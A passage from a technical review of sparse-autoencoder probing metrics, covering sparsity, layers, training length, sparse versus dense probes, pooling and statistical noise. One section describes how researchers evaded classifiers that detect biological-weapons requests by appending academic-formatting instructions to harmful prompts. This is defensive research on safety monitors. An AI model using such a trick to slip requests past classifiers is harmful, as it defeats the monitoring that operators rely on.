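Gao and colleagues varied the number of active latents (L0) in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. The probe score improved as L0 increased, then got worse, and was poor at an L0 of 512. GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so an SAE with 512 active latents is hardly sparse. Many of its latents fire on a large share of tokens, and training puts little pressure on each one to represent something specific.

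When L0 is very low, such as 20, the SAE has to use the few latents that reduce the reconstruction error most for each token, and these may not include one for the language or topic of the text. Absorption also gets worse as L0 falls, because replacing two latents with one saves a larger share of the available activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that moderate values sometimes worked best for sparse probing, and suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their metrics.

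Kantamneni and colleagues found that higher L0 gave better results on Gemma-2-9B. Their average includes probes with up to 512 latents, though, and high L0 especially helps large probes. The probes take their inputs from only the last token of each text. If about 20 latents are active on that token, most of the inputs to a 128-latent probe are zero. A higher L0 gives the probe more nonzero inputs, which is useful for building a classifier but isn't evidence that individual latents match concepts better.

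The ReLU SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues cover the widest range of L0. At a width of 16k, the score stays between 0.796 and 0.808 as L0 rises from 84 to 1,290. At 65k, it rises from 0.776 at an L0 of 107 to 0.819 at 378, then levels off at about 0.81 up to an L0 of 1,924. The score doesn't drop sharply as it does on GPT-2 small. This may be because Gemma-2-2B's activations have three times as many dimensions, but the highest L0 values here are also a large fraction of the number of dimensions.

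For BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 lowered the score in all six pairs of fully trained SAEs, by an average of 0.025. Among the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, the same change raised the score in five of the six pairs. Either experiment alone could have led to a wrong conclusion about sparsity.

An SAE's L0 at test time can also differ from its target. Ghosh and colleagues trained some SAEs on activations chosen to differ from each other as much as possible, rather than on a random sample. The BatchTopK SAEs trained this way with a target of 80 had a measured L0 of 51 to 60, probably because the selected activations were larger than usual. A BatchTopK SAE learns a fixed threshold during training to use at test time, and a threshold suited to large activations would block more latents on ordinary text. A comparison of the two training methods at the same target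 therefore also reflects a difference in sparsity. Neither method was consistently better at sparse probing.

### Layers and language models

Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores for the Gemma Scope SAEs increase at later layers in both Gemma-2-2B (layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42). The latest layer they used in each model is roughly three-quarters of the way through.

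Scores may be higher at layer 19 than at layer 5 because the concept itself is easier to read there, with or without an SAE. Early layers represent mostly individual words, and a language model needs several layers to combine them into something like the topic of an article or a person's profession. The higher scores therefore don't show that SAEs work better at later layers. Hedging probably doesn't explain the trend, because Chanin and colleagues found that it didn't vary much by layer.

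Dense probes follow a slightly different pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found that they did best at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, about halfway through the model, and near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. They used the last token of each text and a different set of tasks, so the results may not carry over to SAEBench. If they do, the sparse probing score on Gemma-2-9B keeps rising past the layer where dense probes do best. Running dense probes on the same layers with SAEBench's texts would show whether later layers concentrate concepts in fewer latents.

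The choice of language model affects scores more than most differences between SAEs do. Averaged over six sparsity levels, the 16k ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained score about 0.80 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.72 on Pythia-160M. That gap is as large as the biggest gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK at a matched width and L0. Karvonen and colleagues also found substantially different patterns on the two models for all metrics that use labelled concepts, including sparse probing. They suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly, so they base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. A new design that does well only on Pythia-160M may have no advantage on a larger model.

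### How much training the score needs

Probing scores reach most of their final level early in training. Karvonen and colleagues tested 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points between 0 and 500 million tokens and found that, on many metrics, the SAEs reached most of their performance by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. Gao and colleagues reported that their probe score improved throughout training for SAEs on GPT-4, which is compatible with this if the later gains are small.

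Ghosh and colleagues trained separate SAEs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from the full 500-million-token run. Averaging their one-latent accuracies on Gemma-2-2B over both widths and all sparsity levels gives:

| Design | SAEs in each average | 5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 4 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.782 |
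| BatchTopK | 4 | 0.752 | 0.736 | 0.730 |
| JumpReLU | 4 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.726 |

Training on a hundred times more data raises the average score by about 0.02 for ReLU and 0.01 for Matryoshka, and lowers it by about 0.02 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The ReLU improvement is the most believable because it comes from 12 SAEs, though part of it is due to the sparsest 16k SAE, which rose from 0.761 to 0.806. The declines could easily be noise, but they could also be real, since absorption in the 65k versions of both designs increased with training.

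Vafaii and colleagues report that, at a width of 524k, BeFOND matches the one-latent accuracy of Gemma Scope after about 6 million training tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used for Gemma Scope. But ordinary SAEs also get close to their final score with very little data. The Matryoshka SAE in the same study reached 0.774 after 50 million tokens, slightly above the 0.7735 of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Most of the apparent saving therefore arises because this score levels off early, so BeFOND's higher final accuracy is better evidence in its favour.

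The latents keep changing long after the score levels off. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a reduced-data SAE with one in the 500-million-token SAE, choosing the pairs that maximized total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as recovered if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents were recovered after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. For ReLU, the shares were 28.4% and 47.3%.

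The standard is strict, and most of the other latents were still related to the final ones. Even after 5 million tokens, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for two-thirds of the BatchTopK latents. But their directions were often quite different, with an average decoder cosine of 0.45. A one-latent probe can still work because it needs only a direction that separates two groups of texts, and a rough version of the final direction may do that nearly as well. Training on 50 million tokens may be enough for a first comparison of probing scores, but there is good reason to train for longer when studying what particular latents represent.

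## Sparse latent probes compared with dense probes

A one-latent probe has to use a direction that the SAE learned without labels, whereas a dense probe uses the labels to find its own direction. The dense probe should therefore do better when correct labels are plentiful and the test texts resemble the training texts. Researchers hoped that latents would help in harder conditions, such as when labels are scarce or wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 tasks and found no consistent advantage for SAEs in any condition they tried. Other studies mostly agree, and much of the debate is now about what the result means.

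### Why latents might have helped

On a single token, a one-latent probe is a special case of a dense probe. Let $w_i$ be latent $i$'s row of the encoder matrix, $b_i$ its bias and $\theta_i$ its threshold, which is zero in a ReLU SAE and learned in a JumpReLU SAE. For any cut-off $t \geq 0$,

$$h_i > t \iff w_i \cdot x + b_i > \max(t, \theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is a cut-off on a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, and a dense probe could learn the same weights. The best possible dense probe is therefore at least as accurate as the best latent. (A probe on several latents can draw a bent boundary, because each latent is zero below its threshold, so a dense linear probe can't always copy it.)

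In practice, a researcher has to estimate the dense probe's weights from a limited number of texts. On Gemma-2-9B there are 3,584 of them, whereas a one-latent probe needs only the right latent and a cut-off. The round clouds used earlier to explain the channel baseline show how much this could matter. Suppose the centres of the two classes are $\delta = 8\sigma$ apart in $d$ = 3,584 dimensions, and the dense probe simply uses the difference between the class averages as its direction. With $m$ training texts per class, the cosine between this direction and the true line between the centres is roughly

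$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d\sigma^2/m}}$$

With 16 texts per class, the cosine is 0.35 and the dense probe gets 92% of new texts right. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 would get 98% right. The dense probe catches up at about 37 texts per class, and with 128 per class it makes almost no mistakes. If the dictionary contains a decent latent and the researcher picks it, that latent could do better than the dense probe with few texts and worse with many. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the dense probe could catch up with far fewer texts.

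### The baselines and the quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues ran most of their comparison on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using the activation at the last token. They picked that layer because the baselines did best there. This choice may slightly favour the baselines, since another layer might concentrate some concepts in fewer latents.

For each task they trained SAE probes with 16 and 128 latents on Gemma Scope SAEs of three widths (16k, 131k and 1 million), which makes six SAE probes. The baselines used the raw activation in five ways:

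- Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which is the usual dense probe.
- PCA regression, which reduces the activation to at most 100 principal components before fitting a logistic regression.
- Nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the training texts with the most similar activations.
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.
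- A multilayer perceptron, here a small neural network with one to three hidden layers.

Each baseline had ten candidate settings, such as different penalty strengths or numbers of neighbours. Logistic regression had the highest test AUC most often, so the more flexible methods rarely helped.

To compare the two sides, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who has several methods available and picks one without seeing the test set. They call this the "quiver of arrows". The practitioner takes the method with the highest validation AUC, and only that method's test AUC counts. The researchers do this once with the baselines $B$ and once with the SAE probes $S$ added, and the benefit of the SAE probes is

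$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B \cup S}\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*_{B}\big)$$

where $p^*$ is the method with the highest validation AUC in each set.

This number can be negative. Suppose the best baseline has an AUC of 0.93 on the validation texts and 0.92 on the test texts, and an SAE probe has 0.94 and 0.90. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe because its validation AUC is higher, and the test AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.90. If the researchers had picked methods by test AUC, adding SAE probes could never have lowered the score, and each extra probe would have been another chance to raise it by luck, even if the probes were useless.

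Picking a probe by validation AUC still involves luck. An AUC of 0.9 on 205 validation texts, split evenly between the classes, has a standard error of about 0.02. Methods tested on the same texts share part of this error, but with six SAE probes to choose from, one will sometimes come out ahead by chance and then do worse on the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may count against SAEs. They also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, without the quiver, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

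### Scarce data, unequal classes and wrong labels

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training texts, an SAE probe was selected from the quiver on 14 of the 113 tasks because it did best on the validation texts. The average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Results on the other 99 tasks were the same either way, so the entire drop comes from those 14.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 texts, and adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any of them, even the smallest, where latents should have helped most. SAE probes were often selected from the quiver at the smallest sizes, but this is weak evidence in their favour. With so few texts, most methods had a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. With two or three texts, they had to use the training texts for validation.

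To test class imbalance, they varied the share of positive texts from 5% to 95% in both the training and test sets. The quiver selected SAE probes more often when the classes were very unequal, again without raising the average AUC. Across these conditions it selected them on up to 40 tasks at a time, so the null result isn't due to a failure to select SAE probes.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random and tested the probes on correct ones. A practitioner could not rely on the validation labels to choose a method, because those contained errors too. The researchers therefore compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the 16k SAE.

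There was a good reason to expect latents to cope well here. If the classes are the same size and a share $f$ of the labels is flipped, the expected mean difference of every latent becomes

$$(1 - 2f)\,\Delta_i$$

With 30% of the labels flipped, the difference in each latent's mean activation between the two classes shrinks to 40% of its true size. Because this factor is the same for all latents, their ranking stays the same on average, though chance variation affects it more. A probe that can use only a few latents is also less able to fit the wrong labels. The SAE probe had a higher AUC than logistic regression on many individual tasks, but it was no better on average.

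In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, Kantamneni and colleagues call their results substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. They write that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. The version of their paper published at ICML in 2025 also concludes that SAE probes win on individual tasks, but that adding them to a set of baselines doesn't consistently improve the set's performance.

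In a repeat of the main experiments on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B with a TopK SAE of width 128k, SAE probes did better than the baselines on a few tasks but not overall. They gave no average improvement when data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or some labels were wrong. This SAE has an L0 of only 55, and a denser one might have done somewhat better, as denser SAEs did on Gemma-2-9B.

### When the test texts differ from the training texts

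Practitioners often have to train a classifier on one kind of text and use it on another. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire built detectors of personal information for the e-commerce company Rakuten. It trained them on synthetic messages to avoid training on real users' data, but they had to work on real messages. A latent that stands for a concept in general might transfer better than a dense probe, which can pick up quirks of the training texts.

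Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, with 300 altered texts for each. In three tasks that involve spotting a phrase, they translated the texts. In three about historical figures, they changed the form of the names or replaced them with cartoon characters. The other two, on grammar and on matching questions to answers, came from an existing collection of harder examples. Because the validation texts no longer resembled the test texts, they again compared logistic regression with probes on a single SAE, this time of width 131k. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

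The clearest failure is a latent that detects the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but whose AUC falls to 0.64 on texts translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one.

An AUC of 0.64 is above chance, so the latent must respond to something in the French texts, perhaps related words or some English that survived translation. If a latent never fires on negative texts and fires on a share $r$ of the positive ones, its AUC is $(1+r)/2$, because the remaining positives tie with the negatives. An AUC of 0.64 would then mean that the latent fires on 28% of the positive texts.

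The other latents in the probe didn't make up for the loss. Of the eight with the largest mean differences in English, none scored above 0.65 in French, and three scored below 0.5. The highest French score, 0.648, belongs to a latent whose automatic description mentions laboratory equipment. That doesn't look like a French version of the concept, so either the description is wrong or the latent responds to a quirk of the test set.

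The same latent would get a nearly perfect score on the benchmark. A high one-latent score on English text therefore shows that the dictionary has a latent for the English phrase, but that latent may not represent the idea of a living room more generally. Translating or rephrasing the test texts is an easy way to check, because the labels stay the same.

### The dispute over pooling

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* had reported a more encouraging result earlier, in October 2024. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on several other synthetic sets and on one written by people. The training data for their SAEs included extra biology text.

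Pooling made a large difference. When the probe used each latent's maximum over the prompt, it beat raw activations on every synthetic set but did slightly worse on the prompts written by people. The SAE's lead was largest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. Bricken and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

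The raw-activation probes in this comparison used either the last token's activation or the maximum of each coordinate across tokens. Taking the maximum makes sense for a latent, which is zero on most tokens and positive when its concept appears. The maximum of a residual stream coordinate has no such meaning. One coordinate's maximum may come from the fifth token and another's from the fiftieth, so the pooled vector mixes values from unrelated tokens. A dense probe on that vector can therefore do badly even if every token's activation is informative.

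Kantamneni and colleagues gave the dense side a better way to pool, the attention probe. It learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token $t$. The vector $v$ detects the concept, as in an ordinary dense probe, and $q$ determines each token's weight. If $x_t \cdot q$ is 6 higher for one of 100 tokens than for the rest, that token gets 80% of the weight, compared with 1% in a plain average.

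SAE probes on 128 latents beat last-token dense probes on 2.2% of the tasks when they also used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used maximum pooling. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the dense side also had a pooled probe, which used attention, and each side used whichever of its last-token and pooled probes had the higher validation AUC.

These percentages make the dispute sound bigger than it is. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random selection of 60 tasks but list scores for 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The change that undercut the case for pooled SAE probes therefore involves five tasks. The AUCs themselves are more informative:

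| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, maximum | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Diseases of the digestive system | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Everyday physics | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Average over 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

(The SAE here has an L0 of 408. Its probes average 0.919 when they use only the last token.)

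On hate speech and places in Manhattan, the pooled SAE probe seems to beat the last-token dense probe only because that probe misses information from earlier in the text. On entertainment news, the pooled SAE probe outperforms both dense probes. But the last-token dense probe has a higher average than the pooled SAE probe, so the case for SAEs was weak even without the attention probe. The attention baseline could probably be stronger, since Kantamneni and colleagues used only a single attention head, meaning one $q$ and one $v$, as noted by EleutherAI, which has run its own tests of attention probes.

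Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention pooling as a possible improvement for both latents and raw activations. Nobody in this exchange tried it on latents, so we still lack a comparison that uses the strongest pooling for both.

### Evidence from OpenAI's monitoring tests

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found a more consistent benefit from pooled latents. They used GPT-4o activations and a TopK SAE with about 512,000 latents to train probes that detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. With enough training data, probes on 1,000 max-pooled latents generally beat dense probes on the last token. Film reviews were an exception when data was scarce, probably because the last token already carries most of the sentiment and the other tokens mostly add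 noise.

Tillman and Mossing's results support two parts of the argument from Kantamneni and colleagues. Taking the maximum of raw coordinates lowered the dense probe's performance, as expected. Most of the SAE probe's lead also disappeared when they used another way to gather information at the last token. They added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a dense probe on the last token of the question. This "prompted probe" roughly matched the SAE probe when there was plenty of data and did better when there was little. It needs extra computation for each passage that the SAE probe doesn't. They didn't test an attention probe, which would have pooled the raw activations without a prompt.

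Tillman and Mossing also probed latents before the TopK step sets most of them to zero. At the last token of film reviews, this did about as well as the dense probe. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ plus a constant, and so is a weighted sum of 1,000 pre-activations. The probe is therefore a dense probe confined to the directions of the selected latents, which makes the result less of a success for SAEs than it seems.

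The SAE probes generalised less well than the dense probes in two of four tests, which covered harassment and violence under two kinds of shift. The gap appeared when the probes were trained on English and tested on other languages. Moving from single messages to multi-turn conversations made less difference. This fits the "living room" result better than Anthropic's success with translated prompts. Anthropic's result may differ because its SAE was trained on extra biology text, or because of the concept being detected, since a request about dangerous pathogens contains many clues and a two-word phrase contains only one.

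The other main positive results come from Gallifant and colleagues (2025). They pooled latents over tokens, converted them to ones and zeros, and trained probes on the entire dictionary rather than a small selection. These probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues object that the dense probes in that study used only one token, which leaves it open to the same doubt as the earlier pooling results. A probe on the entire dictionary also can't show whether any single latent matches a concept, so the study has little bearing on k-sparse probing scores.

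### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a widely discussed negative result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The test set had 3,850 prompts from different datasets, including jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training and harmless prompts that looked harmful.

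Smith and colleagues' dense probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent did clearly worse. With five or more latents, the SAE probe was near perfect on familiar prompts but still slightly behind the dense probe on the new ones. They had expected the dense probe to do better on familiar prompts and the sparse probe to do better on new ones.

The researchers tried several ways to give the SAE a fair test. The public SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's own replies, so the researchers trained them further on conversations that included such replies. This helped single latents considerably but didn't close the gap with dense probes. Choosing latents by L1 regression instead of mean difference gave similar results. Maximum pooling helped only a little, perhaps because the model already gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. A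 dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than one on the original activation, so the SAE had lost some of the information.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports less one-sided results. The researchers looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, the best latents in layer 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 reached about 0.8 accuracy, compared with 0.9 for dense probes. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to four other kinds of question.

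Neither kind of probe was consistently better. Some latents matched the dense probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD. The dense probe did badly on questions about a celebrity's age, which the model can answer only if it has learned about that person, and a few latents did considerably better. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.

Heindrich and colleagues also found good latents in layer 20 for the yes-or-no questions, the celebrity questions and equations with missing values, but they hadn't found these when selecting latents on SQuAD. The dictionary may therefore be better than the transfer results suggest, because the procedure chose latents that suited only the training data. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Someone who needs a reliable classifier would still need labels from the new setting to know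 which latent to pick.

### Finding faults in a dataset

Latents did help several of these teams find shortcuts in their training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. Every harmful example was an instruction, so only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before training the final probes. The dense probe also benefited from the cleaning, so its margin over the SAE might have been smaller if the team had not used the SAE to find shortcuts.

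Bricken and colleagues used a shortcut of this kind to fool their classifiers. One latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit, and its activation made their classifier more likely to rate a prompt as harmless. They added three such instructions, one at a time, to each of 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the dense one then rated almost all of the 900 prompts as harmless. Polite phrases, which they found by looking at the dense classifier's largest weights, were much less effective.

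The dense classifier had learned the same shortcut, but the latent made it easier to find. Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that running a dense probe over a lot of ordinary text can reveal shortcuts too. They still see a practical advantage in SAEs, because public tools already provide descriptions of the latents. A dense probe also gives only one direction per task, so a secondary shortcut may be hard to spot.

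### What the loss means for the metric

Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind results, argued that the experiments test the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs break activations down well. In this view, that claim could be false, so even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept and nothing missing, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones.

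Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree. They write that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest repeating the comparison on models trained on board games, where researchers have a better idea of what the true features are. The model also may not have a single feature for the concept a dataset is meant to label. Suppose the model's feature for harmful requests agrees with the labels on 95% of texts. A latent that captures this feature perfectly would score 95%. A dense probe could score higher by using other information to classify some of the remaining 5% correctly, even though the SAE had made no mistake.

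One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. The researcher also stressed that the team had several reasons for moving away from SAE research, including failures on other tasks and known faults such as absorption. A large gap is a bad sign when the dense probe detects the concept easily, but the cause could be either a faulty SAE or a model that has no single feature for harmful intent.

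Marks considers it a fairer test to let a person choose or exclude latents by their meaning instead of using a statistical rule. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a language model ranked latents by their descriptions. The gain on the translated "living room" texts was small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64. Choosing by meaning can't help much when the dictionary's only good latent for a phrase works in just one language.

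SAE probes can still be useful for comparing dictionaries when they score below a dense probe. The dense probe doesn't use the SAE, so its score is the same ceiling for any two SAEs on the same layer, and either can come closer to it. Most of the comparisons with dense probes also used a much larger k than the benchmark's usual k = 1. On the 46 tasks with listed scores, last-token SAE probes with 128 latents get 97% of the dense probe's AUC above chance. On SQuAD, where the classes are balanced, a single latent gets about 75% of the dense probe's accuracy above chance (0.3 out of 0.4). The single-latent result is better evidence of whether the SAE collects a concept in one place, which the metric is meant to test, while the 128-latent result mostly shows that the SAE preserves information.

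Because sparse latent probes lose to dense probes, the k-sparse probing metric cannot be justified, as it commonly is, by the claim that a higher score shows an SAE would make a better classifier than the dense probe a practitioner already has. Someone who needs a detector for harmful requests should start with a dense probe, with attention pooling if the relevant information may be anywhere in the text, and use SAE latents mainly to check what the probe has learned from its training data.

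## Telling a real difference between two autoencoders from noise

A gap of 0.02 between two SAEs' probing scores may be noise rather than an effect of their designs. Evaluating the same SAE again with another random seed changes its score a little. Retraining it from another random start produces a different dictionary and a different score. Scores also rise and fall between checkpoints saved during a single training run. Chanin measured all three effects, and their sizes differ a lot between SAEBench's original probing test and sae-probes.

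### Evaluating the same autoencoder again

Chanin evaluated four public SAEs five times each, changing only the random seed. He turned off activation storage because reusing saved activations would have made the runs less independent. The table gives the average accuracy over the five runs and the standard deviation, which is the reseed noise.

| SAE | SAEBench, k = 1 | SAEBench, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
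|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16k | 0.756 ± 0.004 | 0.871 ± 0.004 | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.806 ± 0.001 |
| Gemma Scope, 65k | 0.722 ± 0.009 | 0.852 ± 0.003 | 0.763 ± 0.001 | 0.800 ± 0.002 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k | 0.700 ± 0.006 | 0.822 ± 0.003 | 0.690 ± 0.001 | 0.724 ± 0.001 |
| Llama Scope, 32k | 0.782 ± 0.003 | 0.869 ± 0.004 | 0.742 ± 0.003 | 0.785 ± 0.003 |

(Llama Scope is a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.)

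At k = 1, sae-probes is four to nine times steadier on three of the SAEs, and no steadier on the Llama one.

A new seed presumably draws a new sample of texts for each SAEBench task. With 1,000 test texts and an accuracy of 0.72, the standard error from sampling is 0.014 for a single task. Averaging over 35 independent tasks would reduce it to about 0.002. Several tasks share a dataset, so the true standard error of the average is somewhat higher, but probably not as high as 0.009.

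The rest may come from the choice of latent. If two latents have almost the same mean difference on a task, a new sample can change which one ranks first. If one classifies 90% of the texts correctly and the other 60%, swapping them on that one task changes the average accuracy over 35 tasks by nearly 0.009. With k = 5, the probe would probably include both latents, which is consistent with the lower noise at k = 5 on the two SAEs that were noisiest at k = 1.

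Reseeding doesn't change the list of tasks, so a small standard deviation across seeds means the score is repeatable on those tasks. But the comparison between two SAEs could still come out differently on other concepts.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two SAEs have the same true score, and each evaluation adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is unknown, Chanin replaces it with $s$, the standard deviation over five reseeds. Five runs give only a rough estimate (the 95% interval for $\sigma$ goes from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$), so he takes the cut-off from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

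$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot \sqrt{2}\, s = 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this threshold in about 5% of comparisons. The threshold would be only $2.77\sigma$ if $\sigma$ were known exactly.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For $S$ runs per SAE it is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

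Here $s$ is estimated from the runs themselves, pooled over the two SAEs. With only one run of each SAE, there are no degrees of freedom for estimating $s$, so a comparison of single runs has to take $s$ from someone else's runs with different seeds.

| Runs per SAE | Threshold | SAEBench, k = 1 (s = 0.009) | sae-probes, k = 1 (s = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with borrowed s | 3.93s | 0.035 | 0.004 |
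| 2 | 4.30s | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 2.27s | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 1.46s | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.94s | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Chanin gives the same formula, with rounded results of $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five. Those figures are about 30% too low because they leave out the $\sqrt{2}$.

Two runs per SAE seem to do worse than one because two degrees of freedom are too few to estimate the noise well. Someone with two runs per SAE can still use the borrowed $s$, which lowers the threshold to $2.78s$. Borrowing $s$ carries some risk because reseed noise differs between SAEs by a factor of about two on many metrics, and by three on SAEBench at k = 1.

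Using the same seeds for both SAEs can help further if the seed determines which texts are sampled. An unusually hard sample then lowers both scores, so its effect partly cancels in the difference. With five seeds, the researcher computes the difference for each seed and compares the average with $1.24 s_d$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the five differences. Chanin used the same five seeds for every SAE, but his tables give only averages and standard deviations, which aren't enough to compute $s_d$.

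These thresholds apply to a single comparison planned in advance. A sweep over ten settings has 45 pairs. If all ten SAEs were equally good and the noise were 0.009, the best and worst single-run scores would still differ by about 0.028 on average. Researchers should therefore re-evaluate the winner of a sweep with new seeds before reporting its lead.

### Gemma Scope at 16k and 65k

On SAEBench at k = 1, the 16k Gemma Scope SAE averages 0.756 and the 65k one 0.722. If those scores had come from single runs, the gap of 0.034 would have fallen just short of the 0.035 threshold, which assumes both SAEs are as noisy as the 65k one. Using each SAE's own standard deviation (0.004 and 0.009) lowers the threshold to about 0.027, and the gap would pass. But five runs are too few to be sure that the two SAEs differ in noise, so the result would be borderline.

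A borderline result is still informative. If the true gap is 0.034, comparing one run of each SAE would show a gap above 0.035 a little under half the time, but would almost never rank the worse SAE higher.

When the scores are averaged over five runs, the difference between the two SAEs exceeds the noise threshold of 0.013. The 16k SAE therefore has the higher one-latent score on SAEBench's tasks, using SAEBench's pooling and selection rule.

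On sae-probes, the 16k and 65k SAEs both score 0.763 at k = 1. Noise is low enough here that five runs of each would have revealed a gap of 0.003, so this is good evidence that the two are nearly equal on those tasks. Vafaii and colleagues separately evaluated what appear to be the same SAEs and got 0.763 and 0.765 respectively, which are also too close to tell apart. At k = 5, the 16k SAE leads by 0.006 in both studies. That is above the five-run threshold of 0.003 but much smaller than its 0.019 lead on SAEBench at the same k.

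Before crediting width, a researcher should check whether the SAEs have the same L0. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs, lists a measured L0 of 80.5 for the 16k SAE (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*), and its configuration for the 65k SAE gives an average L0 of 72. This difference explains little of the SAEBench gap. In the matched pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 lowered the score by an average of 0.025. Going from 72 to 80 is about a sixth of a doubling, so the 16k SAE's higher L0 would lower its score by around 0.004, yet it scored higher than the 65k SAE.

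Chanin reports an L0 of 124.7 for the 16k SAE, which matches none of the released 16k SAEs on this layer. Their average L0 values are 22, 41, 82, 176 and 445. He probably measured one of them on different tokens from those used for the published averages. Including the beginning-of-text marker could have raised his average, since these SAEs were not trained on it. Measuring both SAEs on the same texts, with the same tokens left out, avoids the problem.

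L0 matters more in comparisons that match it less closely. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs of width 65k that Vafaii and colleagues evaluated on sae-probes, one-latent accuracy rises from 0.736 at an L0 of 21 to 0.779 at an L0 of 297. Across seven widths from 16k to 1 million, with L0 held between 65 and 82, accuracy varies only from 0.751 to 0.765. Judging by how scores rise with L0 at a fixed width, even the difference between an L0 of 72 and 82 accounts for 0.002 to 0.003 of the 0.006 lead at k = 5.

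The two SAEs also differ in training data, with 4 billion tokens for the 16k SAE and 8 billion for the 65k one. There is only one SAE of each width, so even if five evaluations establish that this 16k SAE scores higher than this 65k SAE, another pair trained the same way might come out in the opposite order.

### Training the autoencoder again

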